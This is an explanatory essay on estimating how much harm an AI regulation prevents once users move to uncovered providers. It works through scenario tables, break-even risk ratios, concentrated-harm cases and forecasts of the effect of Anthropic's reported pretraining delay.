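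Ansari expects international agreements to be most useful for verification, because members could share an authority that checks evidence of which model a company is running. Filters and rate limits would still be governed mostly by each country's own law. Ansari compares the task to controlling money laundering, for which governments built a system across more than 200 jurisdictions over thirty years. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by four to nine months, so if an agreement took even a few years, several generations of models would already be public.

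## Estimating net risk reduction in scenario analysis

Nobody can measure how much use will leak before a rule takes effect. A scenario analysis therefore estimates the net reduction in harm under several sets of assumptions, to show which assumptions matter. In a similar exercise, forecasters recently estimated the effect of a restriction that Anthropic placed on itself. They estimated that a six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and that rival companies were probably not the main reason the effect was so small.

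### The delay to Anthropic's next model

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's existing models stayed available and that more than 100 technical employees moved to projects such as alignment.

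The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model behind this estimate. In the model, AI first takes over coding. It then acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them, and finally it improves itself without human researchers. Throughout, software efficiency (how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power) grows according to

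growth in *S* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *T* × *X*

Here *S* is software efficiency, *T* is research taste, *X* is the rate at which the developer runs experiments, and *β* measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. *S* multiplied by the computing power used in training determines the AI's capability, and more capable AI raises *T* and *X*. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, then report the median.

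While a pretraining run is postponed, researchers keep running experiments, so software efficiency keeps growing, if a little more slowly than it would with a new model to help them. When the run starts, it can use everything they learned in the meantime. annawang (2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from a fivefold gain in software efficiency per year. At that rate, six weeks of research would make the postponed run about 20% more efficient.

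Developers can also improve models without pretraining new ones. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on models' pretraining performance, and acknowledged that these limits would not account for progress made outside pretraining.

A shorter restriction can have a larger effect if it slows research itself. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI automated more of its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that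 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that even a 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The estimate of two to three days doesn't show how much of the missing time is due to rivals. An analyst can separate out the rivals' share by first estimating the delay to Anthropic's own progress, then asking whether a rival would reach the same point sooner. If rivals carry on regardless and Anthropic is ahead, the first dangerous system anywhere is delayed by the smaller of Anthropic's own delay and its lead over the nearest rival. The table assumes that Anthropic's own delay is two and a half days and uses invented leads.

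| Case | Anthropic's own delay (days) | Its lead (days) | Delay to the first system anywhere (days) | Lost to research inside Anthropic (days) | Lost to rivals (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues | 2.5 | 60 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Research continues, and a rival is level | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 39.5 | 2.5 |
| Research stops for six weeks | 42 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Research stops, and a rival is close behind | 42 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 22 |

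On this assumption, research inside Anthropic accounts for nearly all of the lost time, even if a rival is level with Anthropic. Rivals could account for a larger share if the published figure already allows for them. But Lifland stresses that the delay does not stop research, which also suggests that the main cause is inside the company. Research that continues at Anthropic is not leakage, because it stays with the covered provider. Programmers who went back to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 disappeared also stayed with Anthropic, so their switch was not leakage either.

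Rivals matter more when a restriction is long or strict. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power AI companies devote to capabilities research would delay the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If one company with a two-month lead adopted the cap alone, a rival could reduce that delay to two months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes a similar argument from Anthropic, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is".

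However, rivals may also slow down or adopt safer practices. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says competition for staff spreads safety practices, because companies become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. Both effects would be negative leakage. Amodei has an interest in this account, but outsiders can partly check it by seeing whether other developers adopt similar delays or waiting periods.

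The number of days of delay also doesn't measure harm. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, risk falls even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before.

### Setting up an estimate

An analyst can apply the same reasoning to a rule that affects users. Suppose a country plans to require companion apps to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and officials want to know how much harm this would prevent.

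The baseline has to include the switching already under way. If people use the covered apps 1,000 times a year, but 100 of those uses would have moved to cheaper foreign apps anyway, the rule can make at most 900 uses safer. Assuming each use causes one unit of harm, a 60% cut in harm per use would then prevent 540 units. An estimate that ignored the switching would put this at 600.

The baseline should also include restrictions that are likely without the new rule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. But according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), forced pauses, failed training runs and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Measuring a new rule against a forecast without slowdowns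 would credit the rule with delays that had other causes.

The analyst next has to name the harm and choose a unit for measuring it. "Risk from companion apps" is too vague to compare between providers. The analyst could instead count conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm, and testers could send the same messages to covered and uncovered apps to see how often each does so. Other harms need their own estimates, because a user's move from one system to another can reduce one harm and increase another. For example, a model running on a teenager's own laptop keeps conversations private but may have no safeguards.

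Listing the destinations separately makes it easier to estimate the risk ratio. Suppose that, of every 100 uses that leave, 30 go to general chatbots that are 0.8 times as harmful as the covered apps, 10 go to small apps that are three times as harmful, and 60 stop. If one use of a covered app causes one unit of harm, the general chatbots add 24 units and the small apps add 30. The small apps receive only a quarter of the use that continues but cause more than half of the added harm, so the analyst should spend more time studying them.

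The analyst then sets low, central and high values for the exit share, the use leakage rate and the risk ratio. Past cases can help with the first two. About half of the viewing time that left restricted pornography sites in the US reappeared at unrestricted ones. That figure is for adults using a different product, so a range of 20% to 80% would reflect the uncertainty for companion apps better than 50% alone. The use leakage rate needs a separate range for later years if open-weight models are likely to catch up.

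Where there is little evidence, the analyst can ask experts. It helps to question each expert separately before they discuss their answers, to ask for a range and the reasons for it, and to include some questions with known answers to show who is overconfident. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowdowns would delay very capable AI by a year or more, and gave its reasons. No comparable panel seems to have estimated an exit share or a risk ratio for an AI rule.

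### Three scenarios

The three scenarios below use the first section's example of 1,000 uses. In that example, the rule cuts harm per use by 60% at covered providers, and the static forecast is a 600-unit reduction in harm. All values are invented.

In the first scenario, unregulated services are poor substitutes for regulated ones, so few people leave, and half of those who leave stop using AI. In the second, unregulated services are close substitutes, so they attract more users, and they are also more harmful. In the third, other countries have adopted the same rule, so people who leave have few unregulated services to choose from.

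| Scenario | Exit share | Use leakage rate | Risk ratio | Gross reduction | Harm added elsewhere | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant substitutes | 10% | 50% | 1.2 | 640 | 60 | 580 |
| Close substitutes | 30% | 80% | 1.5 | 720 | 360 | 360 |
| Shared rules | 10% | 20% | 1.2 | 640 | 24 | 616 |

The rule reduces total harm in all three scenarios. The scenario with close substitutes has the largest gross reduction, but its net reduction is only 60% of the static forecast.

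Sharing the rule with other countries adds only 36 units to the result for distant substitutes, because little use leaked in the first place. With close substitutes, an agreement that cut the use leakage rate from 80% to 20% would raise the net reduction from 360 to 630. International agreement is therefore worth much more when users can easily switch. (These figures leave out the harm that the other countries prevent among their own users.)

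The analyst should vary the values together, because whatever raises one often raises the others. A popular app without safeguards would increase the number of people who leave, the share who continue and the harm they do. If distant and close substitutes are equally likely, the average net reduction is 470, with a one in two chance of getting only 360. Drawing the exit share separately from the other two values would overstate the average, at 500, and understate the chance of getting only 360, at one in four.

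Oscar's calculation raises a similar problem. Adding the panel's answers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts moves the median date for AI that matches top experts seven to nine months later. This assumes that a deliberate slowdown is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. But faster progress could make a slowdown more likely by alarming governments, or less likely by leaving them too little time to act.

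It also helps to simulate each possible future twice, with and without the rule, and record the difference. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, describes a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that predicts AI as good as top experts in February 2029. If AI learns faster to judge which experimental results will be useful in practice, the date becomes June 2027. That one assumption moves the forecast by 20 months, so a delay of two or three days would be undetectable unless the forecaster compared the same simulated future with and without the rule.

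The analyst should report the net reductions along with *break-even values*, at which the net reduction is zero. If the other values stay fixed, the break-even risk ratio is 12.8 with distant substitutes, 3 with close ones and 32 with shared rules. With close substitutes and a risk ratio of 1.5, the break-even exit share is 75%. Break-even values are useful because a reader who doubts that the risk ratio is exactly 1.5 may still be confident that it is below 3.

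A rule also sacrifices some benefits and imposes compliance expenses, so a net risk reduction above zero does not always justify it. If officials consider these losses equivalent to 400 units of harm, the rule is worthwhile with distant substitutes or shared rules but not with close substitutes, so they need to know which scenario applies.

The analyst can name indicators in advance. For companion apps, these could include the time a panel of teenagers spends on each app, the number of new users at apps the rule doesn't cover, and repeated tests of how those apps respond to the same messages. Each indicator needs a threshold that would change the conclusion. For example, officials could agree to revise the rule if, after six months, a fifth of use has left the covered apps and most of it has reappeared at apps that do worse in the tests. Setting the thresholds beforehand makes it harder for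 supporters or critics to explain away the result.

### When a few users do most of the harm

The three scenarios treat every use as equally harmful. For fraud or hacking, a small number of people may cause most of the harm, and they may also be the most determined to continue. In that case, averages across users can greatly overstate the reduction in risk.

A hypothetical service has 1,000 users who together cause 1,000 units of harm. Ten of them cause 800 units, and the other 990 cause 200. A new rule drives away nine of the ten, who do just as much harm elsewhere. Of the other 990, 5% leave, and half of those who leave do as much harm elsewhere as before. Everyone who stays does 60% less harm.

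| Group | Users | Harm before | Harm after at the covered provider | Harm after elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful users | 10 | 800 | 32 | 720 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 200 | 76 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 108 | 725 |

Total harm falls by 167 units, compared with a static forecast of 600, even though only 5.9% of users leave. An analyst who knew the average exit share, use leakage rate and risk ratio would hardly make a better forecast. About 58% of the users who leave continue elsewhere, and the risk ratio is 1 because nobody becomes more harmful by moving. With these values, the first section's formula predicts a net reduction of about 590, more than three times the true figure.

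The formula gives the right answer if the analyst counts harm instead of users. The people who left had caused 730 of the 1,000 units of harm, so the exit share by harm is 73%. More than 99% of that harm continued elsewhere. With these values, the formula gives 167.

The margin for error is also much smaller than it looks. If the nine harmful users who left did 23% more harm at their new provider, perhaps because it had no safeguards, the net reduction would disappear. If all ten harmful users had stayed, the net reduction would have been 599. The result depends almost entirely on what these ten people do, and a survey of ordinary users would probably include none of them.

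Analysts should divide users into groups, such as casual users, professionals and people with malicious aims, before setting any values. The covered provider's abuse records from before the rule can show how concentrated the harm was, though they omit abuse the provider did not detect.

Concentrated harm can also make a rule more effective than you would expect from the averages. If the people most at risk from a companion app are too attached to leave it, the safeguards still cover most of the harm.

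### Exercises and simulations

The formula can only include responses that the analyst has thought of. A *table-top exercise*, in which people play regulators, AI companies, resellers and users, can reveal others. An organizer announces the rule, and the players decide what to do over several rounds so that they can react to one another. Someone playing a small app developer might start advertising to users whom a covered app had turned away, or someone playing the covered provider might leave the market.

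An exercise can add a destination to the list or show that the order of events matters. But it can't be used to estimate the exit share, because a dozen players are a tiny sample and they risk nothing by making bold moves. People can also mistake a vivid story for a central forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew partly on war games for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about superhuman AI. To prevent misunderstanding, they later added a note explaining that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely when they published, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

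Simulations of many interacting users can show how small differences between users lead to very different outcomes. Suppose ten friends use the same companion app. One leaves as soon as a new rule takes effect, another leaves once one friend has gone, a third leaves once two have gone, and so on, until all ten have left. If the second friend instead waits until two others have gone, only the first one leaves. This change in one person reduces the share who leave from 100% to 10%.

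This could matter for AI services, since people often learn about alternatives from one another. Teenagers leaving Character.AI asked for suggestions on Reddit, and Italians shared advice on X about how to reach ChatGPT. A simulation can also model how providers the rules don't cover improve as they gain customers, which would attract newcomers whom the formula doesn't count.

However, a simulation needs many more assumptions, including who talks to whom and how quickly companies respond. A good test would be whether it can reproduce a known case, such as the contrast between Britain's narrow and broad piracy blocks. Even a simulation that passes could do so for the wrong reasons, because an analyst with enough settings to adjust can match almost any single case.

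### Invented numbers and false precision

Three of the numbers behind the net reduction of 360 units are guesses. Critics can reasonably object that the arithmetic makes the guesses seem more reliable than they are, and that officials will remember the 360 and forget how it was derived.

Models of AI progress face the same objection. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model has 33 adjustable values, and changing one could move its forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR. That value describes whether each further gain in the length of tasks AI can complete comes more easily than the last, and METR suspects nobody can yet estimate it well.

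METR's simpler model predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research in the early 2030s. Varying its eight adjustable values one at a time shows that two have a large effect on that date and the others matter much less. An analyst can test an estimate of a rule's net risk reduction in the same way. In the scenario with close substitutes, raising the exit share by a tenth, from 30% to 33%, lowers the net reduction by 24 units. Raising either the use leakage rate or the risk ratio by a tenth lowers it by 36 units. Better evidence about what happens to users after they leave would therefore help more than an equally large improvement in the estimate of how many leave.

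A stronger reply is that calculating a break-even value takes fewer guesses. The analyst can assume the worst case, in which everyone who leaves covered providers continues elsewhere, and calculate how harmful the uncovered providers would have to be to cancel the rule's whole benefit. For a rule that cuts harm by 60% at covered providers, the answer depends only on the share of the original harm caused by the people who leave.

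| Share of the original harm caused by people who leave | Risk ratio above which the rule does net harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 |
| 30% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 73% | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1 |

If the people who leave caused at most 30% of the harm, an official only needs to judge whether uncovered providers are more than 2.4 times as harmful, without estimating the use leakage rate or an exact risk ratio. If that share is 73%, as in the example of unequal users, the threshold is so close to 1 that nobody could be confident of the answer. Officials can also use the table to see when the evidence is too weak to support a rule.

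Break-even values are less useful for judging the size of the benefit. If the rule must prevent at least 400 units of harm to justify its costs, the threshold in the 30% row falls from 2.4 to about 1.07, and a rough judgment may no longer be enough.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how a comparison can be more robust than the numbers behind it. In its economic model, an AI developer divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers alone or also from capabilities research depends on how much customers will gain once the developer finishes its frontier research. If that gain is above a certain threshold, the developer should take the computing power only from customers.

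If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, devoting more of the customers' computing power to safety early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on a starting probability that nobody knows, but the threshold is the same in both cases. The threshold does change when Gan varies other assumptions, including the cost of delay and how much customers value the service, so a critic of the result would need to challenge those.
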